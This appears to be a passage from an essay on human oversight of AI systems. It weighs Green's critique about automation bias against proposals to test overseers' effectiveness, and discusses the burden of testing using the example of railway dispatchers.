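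Other researchers accept much of Green's diagnosis but still support oversight. Langer and colleagues cite Green in support of testing whether overseers are effective in practice, and think better screens, staff selection and working conditions could improve the results. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards under the AI Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias. In the experiments, training and answering first both reduced errors when the AI was wrong, which gives these replies some support. But many people still followed wrong advice and the benefits depended heavily on the task, which supports Green.

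The main practical objection to requiring evidence is the burden it creates. Langer and colleagues warn that testing takes specialist knowledge and that uncertainty about compliance is hardest on small organisations. If a railway with five dispatchers planted one error per dispatcher each month, it would get only 60 results a year. It could pool results with other railways that use the same software, but a good average might then hide one control room where dispatchers are too busy to check anything.
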